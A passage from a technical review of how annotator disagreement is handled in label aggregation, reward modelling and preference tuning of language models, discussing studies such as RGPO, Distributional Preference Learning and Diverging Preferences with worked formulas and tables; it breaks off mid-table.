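Here, bias is a systematic departure from a stated target, such as the share of a population that finds a comment offensive. Noise is a departure with no consistent direction. Whether a model is biased depends on the target. It can be unbiased with respect to the majority label but biased with respect to public opinion.

An effect is due to the modeller's choices if building or training the model differently on the same individual labels would change that effect. Suppose 30% of a population finds a certain kind of comment offensive, but only 20% of the available annotators do. A model trained on their individual labels would predict 20%. Panels of five drawn from these annotators would return an "offensive" majority only about 6% of the time, so a model trained on majority labels would predict 6%. The drop from 20% to 6% comes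 from aggregation, so the modeller can undo it by using individual labels. The drop from 30% to 20% comes from the choice of annotators, and undoing it requires different annotators or outside information about the population.

| Source | Side | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Who labelled | Data | Bias, if annotators differ from the intended population |
| Instructions | Data | Bias, if they define the task differently from its intended use, or noise, if they are unclear |
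| Careless answers | Data | Noise, or bias if careless annotators favour one label |
| Few labels per item | Data | Noise in each item's soft label |
| Aggregation | Modeller | Bias towards the majority |
| Loss | Modeller | Bias, if it gives some annotators' labels too little weight |
| Architecture | Modeller | Bias, if the model can't represent differences between annotators or misreads some kinds of text |
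| Filtering | Modeller | Bias, if it removes dissenters |
| Random seed | Modeller | Noise |

Responsibility also depends on what the dataset's creators release. If they publish only majority labels, or filter out annotators before publication, later modellers cannot undo those choices, which become part of the data they work with.

### Changing only the random seed or the architecture

The random seed sets details such as the order of the training examples, and developers rarely have a reason to prefer one seed to another. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the seed. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published reference model. Across four test datasets, 34% of the texts received conflicting answers from these versions.

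That figure grows with the number of versions, and two versions disagreed on an average of only 8.3% of texts. But the conflicts cannot come from differences in the labels, because every version had the same labels. The conflicts were more common on texts that human annotators disagreed about, but they also occurred on texts where annotators were unanimous. A model can therefore be uncertain about a text even when people agree on it.

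The noise also affected some groups more than others. The 35 versions gave conflicting answers on about 35% of anti-LGBTQ texts and about 30% of texts attacking women or men. For a second classifier, conflicts were more than twice as common on racist texts as on texts attacking women or men.

In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) studied how much the difficulty scores of images vary between training runs, using several measures, including average accuracy and loss during training. Scores varied most for the hardest images. When they averaged scores over five runs and divided the images into an easier and a harder half, a second set of five runs put 5–20% of the images in the other half. On WinoGrande, Swayamdipta and colleagues had found correlations of at least 0.75 between runs with different random seeds, which is high enough to give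 a stable overall map of the dataset but not to classify each example reliably. Kwok and colleagues warn that using such scores to identify individual mislabelled examples is error-prone.

Architecture had a more systematic effect. Many images were consistently harder for one kind of model than for another, and the scores of eight images were enough to reliably distinguish two architectures. If a text is hard for one model and easy for another, its label cannot fully explain the difficulty. Before blaming the label, a developer should at least check that the text stays hard across several seeds and architectures.

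### Changing only the training target

*Same Target, Different Basins* compared ways of training an image classifier on photographs that many people had labelled. The cross-entropy compares the model's predictions with the full distribution of votes, so lower is better. The last column shows how well the model's uncertainty about an image tracked the spread of human votes.

| Training method | Cross-entropy | Accuracy | Correlation with human uncertainty |
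|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.73 | 85.7% | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 0.63 | 85.9% | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 0.55 | 88.2% | 0.25 |
| Soft labels | 0.51 | 86.9% | 0.39 |

Label smoothing moves a fixed share of every target to the other labels, regardless of how people voted. Mixup trains the model on blends of two images and their labels. Both are general ways to prevent overconfidence, so comparing them with soft labels helps test Plank's worry that soft labels might work only as regularization. Label smoothing achieved nearly half of soft labels' improvement in cross-entropy. Mixup achieved about four-fifths and had the highest accuracy. But both were worse than soft labels, and even majority labels, at identifying which images divided people, so the votes carried information that general softening could not replace.

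*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the benefit of correcting labels from the benefit of keeping annotators' disagreement. It compares image classifiers trained on the original labels, on majority labels from a new round of annotation, and on soft labels from that same round. The difference between the first two shows the effect of correction, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of keeping the disagreement. On the more ambiguous of two datasets, soft labels raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points over the new majority labels for every architecture tested. The same design would work well for offensive language, where researchers could also ask the original annotators which labels they had given by mistake.

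### The same comparison in a large language model

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, changed the training target for a 7-billion-parameter language model. One of their datasets was ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. For each pair of sentences, the model wrote several answers, each giving a probability for every label. Reinforcement learning made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. A formula calculated the reward directly from the human labels, so the results do not depend on a reward model, which could have its own problems with contested comparisons.

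| Training | Distance from human distribution | Accuracy against majority label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Reward for probability on the majority label | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Reward for matching the distribution | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| The same, with more weight on contested items | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Training on the majority label made the model better at choosing that label but worse at estimating how people would split, mainly on contested pairs. On a measure of overlap with the human distribution, where 1 is perfect, the majority-trained model scored 0.970 on the least contested pairs. On the most contested pairs it scored 0.693, compared with 0.844 for the untrained model. The human labels were the same throughout, so the modeller's choice of training target caused the decline.

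This is stronger evidence of a limited model than the reversal in DisCo's confidence, but it partly follows from how the reward is defined. The majority-label reward, like the loss on majority labels, favours certainty, so a model that learns to maximize it must move away from the human distribution on contested pairs. The gain in accuracy is more surprising, since the distribution reward was not directly based on the majority label. That reward may have helped by giving partial credit to nearly correct answers. Testing a graded reward based only on the majority label would show whether the actual split among annotators mattered.

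The benefit of the extra weight on contested items is less clear. The weight multiplies all the rewards for an item by the same number, but the training formula then divides by the spread of those rewards, which has grown by the same factor. The weight therefore nearly cancels out, except on unanimous items, where it is zero and the model learns nothing. The improvement from 0.192 to 0.181 may be due to chance differences between runs. On GoEmotions, the weighted version was slightly further from the human distribution than the unweighted one (0.465 compared with 0.449).

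Majority training sometimes helped. It reduced the distance from the human distribution from 0.681 to 0.542 on GoEmotions, and from 0.640 to 0.580 on a dataset of emotional speech. The untrained model was so far from the human distribution that learning the most common answer was an improvement. Training to match the distribution was still better on both datasets.

Even the best model could be wrong about an individual item. For one pair of sentences, 45% of people said the second sentence followed from the first, 17% were neutral and 38% saw a contradiction. The untrained model gave contradiction a probability of 100%. After training on the distribution, the model gave 50% to neutral and 30% to contradiction, leaving 20% for the most popular answer. Its soft accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.67, but it now gave the highest probability to the answer that the fewest people had chosen. Wu and colleagues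 did not test open-ended answers, which have no fixed list of labels for a model to spread its probability over.

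## What preference tuning does with contested comparisons

For open-ended answers, developers usually take rewards from a reward model instead of calculating them directly from human labels as Wu and colleagues did. The reward model turns annotators' votes into scores, and reinforcement learning turns those scores into behaviour. The share given to the minority's preference can shrink at either stage.

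### From votes to a reward gap

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers and d = r(A) − r(B) is the gap between them, the probability that a person prefers A is

σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

A gap of zero means an even chance, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap grows. Training uses the same cross-entropy as for soft labels. If a share p of annotators prefers A, the loss is

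L(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

The derivative of this loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(d) = p, which rearranges to

d = log(p / (1 − p))

For a 3–2 split the best gap is log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. For a 4–1 split it is 1.39.

A majority label replaces p with 1, as if all five annotators had agreed. The derivative becomes σ(d) − 1, which is negative for every d, so a larger gap always lowers the loss and no finite gap minimizes it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues more generally that aggregation determines which valid interpretations reach the learning system.

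In practice the gap stays finite, because developers stop training early and because similar pairs get opposite labels. Suppose 60% of people would prefer the more detailed answer in each of many similar pairs. As with the tweets earlier, majority votes from panels of five would exaggerate that share to about 68%, and a reward model that cannot tell the pairs apart would learn a gap of 0.77. If a single annotator labeled each pair, as happened with most of InstructGPT's comparisons, the gap would be 0.41, because about 40% of the labels would still record the minority preference.

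### How optimisation sharpens a split

Even if the reward gap between two answers accurately reflects how annotators split, it would not help the minority if reinforcement learning simply maximised the reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of a 51–49 split. The first answer has a slightly higher reward, so the language model learns to give it every time. They call this preference collapse, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists it among the standard results for training without a penalty.

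Developers do add a penalty, which grows as the language model moves away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The quantity to maximise is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where β is the penalty weight. The best possible policy gives each answer y a probability

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Dividing the expression for A by the one for B, and putting in the honest gap, gives

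π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the exponent is 10. If the two answers were equally likely before tuning, a 60–40 split among annotators becomes odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives the majority's answer 98% of the time.

| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 55% | 60% |
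| 60% | 60% | 69% | 88% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

The reward model is accurate here, and the sharpening comes entirely from dividing its reward gap by a small β. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same optimum and so sharpens in the same way.

The result also depends on the reference model. If it gave A only 1% of the probability that the two answers share, multiplying the odds by 58 raises A to just 37%, and the answer that 40% of people prefer remains more likely. Xiao and colleagues found that such lopsided starting points were common in pairs of answers sampled from two small language models. The reference model's probabilities for a pair were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, since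 every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. These figures are for exact wordings, but many different sentences can express the same opinion, so the odds between two opinions may be less extreme.

To fix this, Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. The best policy is then proportional to exp(r), so a 60–40 split in preferences leads the model to give the two answers in a 60–40 ratio, whatever the reference model was like. When the bonus covered all possible texts, it also rewarded gibberish, and one model's perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable its text is) rose from about 7 to more than 2,300. A second version applies the bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model. This brought the language model's preferences closer to the reward model's, but still far from matching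 them. The divergence between the two fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B.

It isn't obvious that a chatbot should match the split. Suppose 60% of users want answer A, 40% want answer B, and each user gets one answer. A model that always gives A satisfies 60% of users, while one that randomly gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Sharpening toward the majority answer is therefore reasonable if the developer cannot tell users apart and wants to satisfy as many as possible. It is harder to defend if users ought to see the minority's answer, or if the minority has more at stake.

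### One score for two groups

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they were following. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer here by its average share of wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

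A Borda count can pick a different winner than majority rule. Suppose a user asks whether the Black Lives Matter tweet from earlier is offensive, and annotators rank three answers: "yes", "no" with an explanation, and a bare "no". Sixty percent of annotators find the tweet offensive and rank "yes" first, the explained "no" second, and the bare "no" last. The other 40% rank the explained "no" first, the bare "no" second, and "yes" last.

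| Answer | Wins against "yes" | Wins against explained "no" | Wins against bare "no" | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Explained "no" | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Bare "no" | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The explained "no" gets the highest reward, even though 60% of annotators prefer "yes" to it, because everyone prefers it to the bare "no". After optimisation with a penalty weight of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the language model would give the explained "no" about 95% of the time. Without the bare "no" among the options, "yes" would have led by 0.41 in reward, and the model would have given it 98% of the time. The outcome therefore depends on which answers were available for comparison, and nobody chose them with this effect in mind.

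Annotators who understood the rule could exploit it. If the 60% pretended to prefer the bare "no" to the explained one, the averages would become 60%, 40% and 50%, and "yes" would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive to misreport.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' own example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps Americans on low incomes. Most of the students who give feedback are well off and would rather read about something else. Some invented numbers show the effect:

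| Students | Share | Value of answer without the grant | Value of answer with the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 80% | 6 | 5 |
| Low income | 20% | 1 | 10 |
| Average | | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Mentioning the grant is better on average, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out. A reward model that fits these comparisons accurately scores leaving it out 1.39 higher, and with a penalty weight of 0.1 the odds against mentioning the grant reach about a million to one. Keeping every individual label would not help, because the labels do not record that the low-income students gain nine points and the others lose one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. They add that giving extra weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

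*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the reward model as fitting a "mythical" user who best explains everyone's comparisons, and calculates how poorly real users might fare. Suppose each user's satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and a user comparing the best possible answer with the worst picks the best 99.3% of the time. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the highest achievable average satisfaction. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average, reaches this limit. The standard method guarantees less, and its penalty for moving away from the reference model can lower the guarantee much further. These results describe mathematically constructed worst cases, and typical losses may be small.

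### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels behind two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5 in about 12,000 pairs, and the researchers took the difference between the two ratings as the preference. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. That was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

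The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, with agreement (kappa) just under 0.6. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request has several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
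| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and either could suit a reasonable person. Another user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what a database server does, while the other displayed a command prompt.

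Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not annotator error, but the table supports this less strongly than it appears to. Its last row counts mistakes in the chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, which annotators may miss or take more or less seriously. Xu and colleagues apparently read that row as annotation error when they cite the study as showing that such error accounts for fewer than a quarter of cases. The taxonomy has no category for inattentive annotators. If someone had clicked at random on the necklace pair, a researcher looking for a sensible explanation would still have attributed the disagreement to the difference in length. The study also didn't classify pairs on which annotators agreed, which would have shown how often the taxonomy's causes are present without producing disagreement. Some of the disagreement is probably momentary,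 since people often reverse their own preferences when they see a pair again.

Even so, people plausibly have lasting tastes in length and format, and these account for far more of the list than moral disagreement does. The minority views that a reward model suppresses may mostly be preferences for shorter answers.

### Why keeping every label did not help

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, using either majority labels or every individual label. They then measured the models' confidence on held-out pairs as the average predicted probability that the higher-scoring answer would win.

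| | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a preference | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Annotators agreed on a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Training on every label lowered confidence, as the formula for the best gap predicts. But it also lowered confidence on undisputed pairs, whereas a developer would want a drop only on contested pairs.

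To test for that, the researchers tried to identify pairs with strongly diverging preferences by treating a small reward gap as a sign of disagreement. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair ranks above a randomly chosen uncontested one, which is 0.5 by chance. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance, and using all the labels changed almost nothing. Two larger reward models released by other developers scored 0.49 and 0.40.

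A reward model's only input is the text. Suppose it cannot use that text to distinguish pairs on which annotators split 5–0 from pairs on which they split 3–2, and the dataset contains equal numbers of each. If it is trained on majority labels, the probability it assigns to the majority's choice approaches 1 for both kinds of pair. Training on every annotator's label instead leads it to predict 0.8 for both, the average share of annotators who sided with the majority. This makes its confidence better calibrated across the whole dataset, but it still cannot identify which pairs are contested.

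The other reason is that a gap near zero is correct both when all annotators find two answers equally good and when half strongly prefer the first and half strongly prefer the second. Agreed ties have small gaps, so a search for disagreement among small gaps will find ties first. For example, a model trained to predict aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings had an average gap of 1.57 points on agreed preferences, 1.22 on diverging pairs and 0.86 on agreed ties. If the test counted agreed ties as uncontested, this would help explain why the scores fell below chance.

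### Predicting a range of scores

A distributional reward model replaces the single score with a range of scores that different people might give. Siththaranjan and colleagues' simplest version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer and treats people's scores as following a bell curve. The probability that someone prefers A is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

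They tested the idea on a preference dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture is not told which standard applied to which pair. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, it scored a harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgements. The distributional models did no better when the researchers ranked answers by the middle of the predicted range. Ranking by the bottom of the range instead cut the best version's rate from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. An answer that is very helpful but also very harmful has a wide predicted range, so ranking by the bottom of that range counts against it.

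The researchers in this experiment knew that the hidden context was a difference in instructions. Differences in taste are harder to find, partly because a plain comparison contains little information. A 60–40 split fits any pair of answers whose mean scores differ by 0.25 of the combined standard deviation. The means could be close together with little variation between people, or far apart with a lot. Only the pattern across many pairs can distinguish these cases.

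Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained on ties and on the strength of each preference. In their version, a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, a difference of up to 1.5 means a slight preference, and anything larger means a significant one. Two pairs with the same average difference of zero then lead to very different predictions:

| Standard deviation of the difference | A much better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B much better |
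|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (an agreed tie) | 0.1% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 (a contested pair) | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

A Bradley–Terry model would give both pairs a gap of zero. Zhang and colleagues also tried a classifier that predicts how many annotators would give an answer each rating from 1 to 5 and flags answers likely to receive both 1s and 5s. Accuracy in the next table is how often a model correctly predicts which answer an annotator chose.

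| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, direction of preference only | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, with ties and strength | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
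| Rating classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, in the third row, detected some disagreement but lost much of its accuracy in predicting which answer people prefer. Adding ties and preference strength restored that accuracy. Developers who collect only a forced choice between two answers discard this information before any aggregation.

An AUROC of 0.65 is better than chance, but it still means that an uncontested pair ranks above a contested one about a third of the time. That may be accurate enough for deciding which pairs deserve more annotators, but not for deciding which to delete. Zhang and colleagues did not tune a language model with these rewards, so their study does not show whether the chatbot's behaviour would change.

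### Judge models also pick winners

Developers often evaluate a chatbot by asking another language model to compare the chatbot's answers with a rival's. Zhang and colleagues tested the Arena-Hard benchmark's widely used prompt for these judge models and recorded how often the judge named a winner instead of declaring a tie.

| Human annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
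| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge named a winner on strongly contested pairs at least as often as on undisputed ones. Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call these pairs ties. That seems too strict, since a pair can count as contested even when three of four annotators prefer the same answer, and a judge that picks that answer reports the majority view correctly. More seriously, the judge's choices on contested pairs favoured particular policies. When one answer complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the complying answer won 68% of the time and lost 18%. Among refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while those that plainly said the model could not comply won 22%.

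Scores were similarly skewed for ambiguous requests, where answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10 and answers that asked the user what they meant averaged 6.9. Khurana and colleagues' distinction between ambiguous and polyphonic items suggests that either response can be sensible, but tuning a chatbot to win such comparisons will make it less likely to ask clarifying questions.

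Zhang and colleagues used their rating classifier to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. Of the 50 prompts the classifier ranked as most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's judge favoured compliance every time. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing prompts like these from tests of general ability. This would stop the tests from penalising a reasonable policy, but they would then no longer show how a chatbot handles disputed prompts.

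### The noise view in 2026

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, published in July by Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), treats disagreement in preference tuning as error around a true answer. They object that existing methods treat a 3–2 vote just like a 5–0 vote. Perspectivists make the same complaint, but the solution proposed here, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), is very different from theirs.

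RGPO assumes that each comparison has a hidden true preference, which can be A, B or a tie. It estimates these preferences together with a confusion matrix for each annotator, using Dawid and Skene's procedure, and discards every pair whose estimated preference is a tie. It then weights the remaining pairs by how far reliable annotators agreed. For each pair it calculates the entropy H of the votes in bits, weighting each vote by the annotator's estimated reliability and ignoring ties, and sets s = 1 − H. The pair's weight in the DPO loss is

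w = ½ × [tanh(s / λ) + 1]

where λ controls how steeply the weight rises.

If the annotators are equally reliable, a 3–2 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so s is 0.03. With λ set to 1, its weight is 0.51, compared with 0.64 for a 4–1 split and 0.88 for a unanimous vote. The weight never falls below one half, because s is never negative. More importantly, multiplying a pair's loss by a constant doesn't change where the loss is lowest. The chosen answer still has a target of 1, so the 3–2 pair pushes the gap to grow without limit, though more slowly, whereas a soft label would stop it at 0.41.

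Most of RGPO's effect on contested pairs therefore comes from the first step. The share of pairs labelled as ties, none of which were used to train the language model, rose from 12% under simple aggregation to 29% under RGPO in MultiPref, and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2.

Huang and colleagues added RGPO to three tuning methods, on two datasets and two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They measured win rates against older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. RGPO raised 32 of 36 win rates, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. For Llama 3 tuned with DPO on MultiPref, the results were as follows, with AlpacaEval 2 adjusted for the length of answers:

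| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with simple aggregation | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Dropping the pairs annotators were least confident about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO's weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO's estimated preferences only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The weights alone did almost nothing, as expected from the calculation above. Most of the gain came from estimating the preferences and dropping ties. It is less clear whether that gain depends on knowing which annotators are reliable. HelpSteer2 has no annotator identifiers, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the annotator, and RGPO still helped. The positions might carry real information about annotators, or removing hard pairs might help regardless of how annotators are scored. Comparing RGPO with training on majority labels, after dropping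 the same number of the most evenly split pairs, would distinguish the two explanations.

Huang and colleagues say that the hidden preference is a statistical summary and "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer". But like Dawid and Skene's method, theirs can treat a consistent taste as unreliability. An annotator who likes shorter answers than most colleagues do could therefore be given less weight on questions that have nothing to do with length. In MultiPref, the lowest reliability scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs, so the model had little evidence about them.

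### Could the benchmarks show what was lost?

Higher win rates show that a judge model favoured answers from RGPO's language models more often. They don't show whether people with minority preferences were worse served, because both benchmarks give only one verdict per prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge model given Arena-Hard's instructions picks a winner as readily on contested pairs as on undisputed ones.

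Suppose that on each of 100 prompts, the same 60% of people prefer one answer and the other 40% prefer another. One chatbot always gives the majority's answer, while a second gives the majority's answer on 60 prompts and the minority's on 40. A judge that sides with the majority will score the first chatbot higher. Scored separately for each group, the first chatbot satisfies the majority every time and the minority never, while the second satisfies the majority 60% of the time and the minority 40%. A developer may still prefer the first chatbot, but needs the separate scores to see the tradeoff between the two groups.

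Model rankings can also stay the same when the underlying preferences differ. *Whose Gold?* reports that crowd workers and experts disagreed substantially about individual MultiPref items, yet their labels ranked six language models in the same order. Six models are easy to rank consistently if their quality differs enough. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would have a 0.86 probability of changing the ranking.

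Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, report a result that seems to contradict RGPO's. They collected ratings of chatbot answers on gender-related topics from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then tuned seven language models with DPO, comparing five ways of handling disagreement among raters. They measured each effect as the change in a toxicity score relative to an untuned model, so a larger fall is better.

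| Ratings used | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Using all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a meaningful signal. The second row makes this doubtful, because averaging the ratings worked almost as well and an average does not preserve disagreement. Two people who answer 1 and 5 have the same average as two who answer 3. Averaging does keep a finer scale and some influence for the people outside the majority.

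The amount of data could explain the last row. People disagreed about 85% of the answers, so requiring full agreement would leave only about 260 of 1,761. RGPO also discards contested data, but it starts with more than 10,000 pairs and keeps about 70% of them. Discarding contested data may be very harmful when little data remains, but harmless or even helpful when there is plenty left.

Neither experiment measured what happened to minority preferences. Ali and colleagues' toxicity scores came from GPT-4o-mini, which again applies one standard to everybody. In their other experiment, which is more relevant, models tuned on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than models tuned on men's, by 0.035 on the same scale, and models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives'. The effects are small, but each group contributed the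 same number of ratings, so they suggest that differences between annotators affect the tuned chatbot's answers.

### What developers disclose

Whether a commercial chatbot has lost minority preferences depends on how its developer recruited annotators, combined their votes and filtered the results. Developers used to disclose more about these choices. OpenAI's account of InstructGPT described its contractors and how it chose them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that, for its early preference data, it largely let crowd workers rely on their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis which found that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

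Public datasets show only part of the disagreement among annotators. HelpSteer2, which Nvidia helped create, first appeared with only average scores, and Zhang and colleagues note that its creators had left out samples with high disagreement. That release contained about 10,000 pairs, compared with 12,000 in the later version with individual labels. Anyone who trained on the first release was using filtered data and could not inspect the samples that had been removed.

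Written principles do not remove disagreement over which answer is better, because the principles can conflict. Anthropic's constitutional method, for example, has a language model judge answers by a list of principles, drawing one at a time. If a user describes a headache, "be helpful" may favour suggesting an aspirin, while "refer to experts" may favour suggesting a doctor. A person or a model has to decide which principle takes priority, and a preference label alone does not record that decision.

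Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how much discretion this leaves annotators. They took 21 principles that members of the public had helped write and had GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favoured in pairs from two safety datasets. Sometimes the principles conflicted, and sometimes none favoured either answer. Even when all the principles that favoured an answer favoured the same one, human annotators had chosen the other 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% of the time in a dataset from Peking University.

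Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is unfair to the annotators, who had never seen the 21 principles. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some of them. Its own rate of "arbitrary" choices was below 1%, but that mostly reflects consistency with its own judgments. More importantly for preference tuning, reward models fitted to the human labels reproduced much of the pattern, departing from the principles in 21–23% of the cases in Anthropic's data. A reward model can therefore carry over annotators' departures from a set of principles, whether mistakes or considered objections. To tell which they were, a developer would need the rules the annotators actually followed, their individual labels and, ideally, their reasons.

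## How well tuned language models represent human disagreement

Disagreement can disappear during supervised instruction tuning, before preference tuning begins, because developers often turn a labelled dataset into prompts with one correct answer each. For the Black Lives Matter tweet, the prompt might be "Is this offensive?" followed by the tweet, and the developer must choose which reply the model should learn to give.

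### What to write as the answer

Suppose five annotators split 3–2, and the training data contains many similar tweets that 60% of people would find offensive.

| Answer in the training file | What the model learns from this tweet alone | What it learns from many similar tweets |
|---|---|---|
| The majority label | "Offensive", with near certainty | "Offensive", with a probability of about 0.68 |
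| One annotator's label, drawn at random | Whichever label came up, with near certainty | "Offensive", with a probability of 0.60 |
| "About 60% would call this offensive" | That sentence, with near certainty | A mixture of percentages centred on 60% |

A random label misrepresents opinion about any single tweet, but the errors cancel out over many tweets. Training a model to state a proportion teaches it to describe opinion instead of giving a verdict. It can also make the model overstate agreement, because the usual training loss compares words and gives no credit for writing "80%" when the training example has "100%". If 90% of people find a comment offensive, most five-person panels will be unanimous about it, so a model trained on their percentages and set to give its most likely answer will write "100%".

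In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) compared similar options using American opinion surveys. They trained Llama-2-7B on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center, specifying which group of people had answered, and tested it on new Pew questions and on a different survey. The table gives the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move along the ordered answers to turn the model's distribution into the human one.

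| Training target | New Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| No survey training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| The most common answer only | 0.163 | 0.178 |
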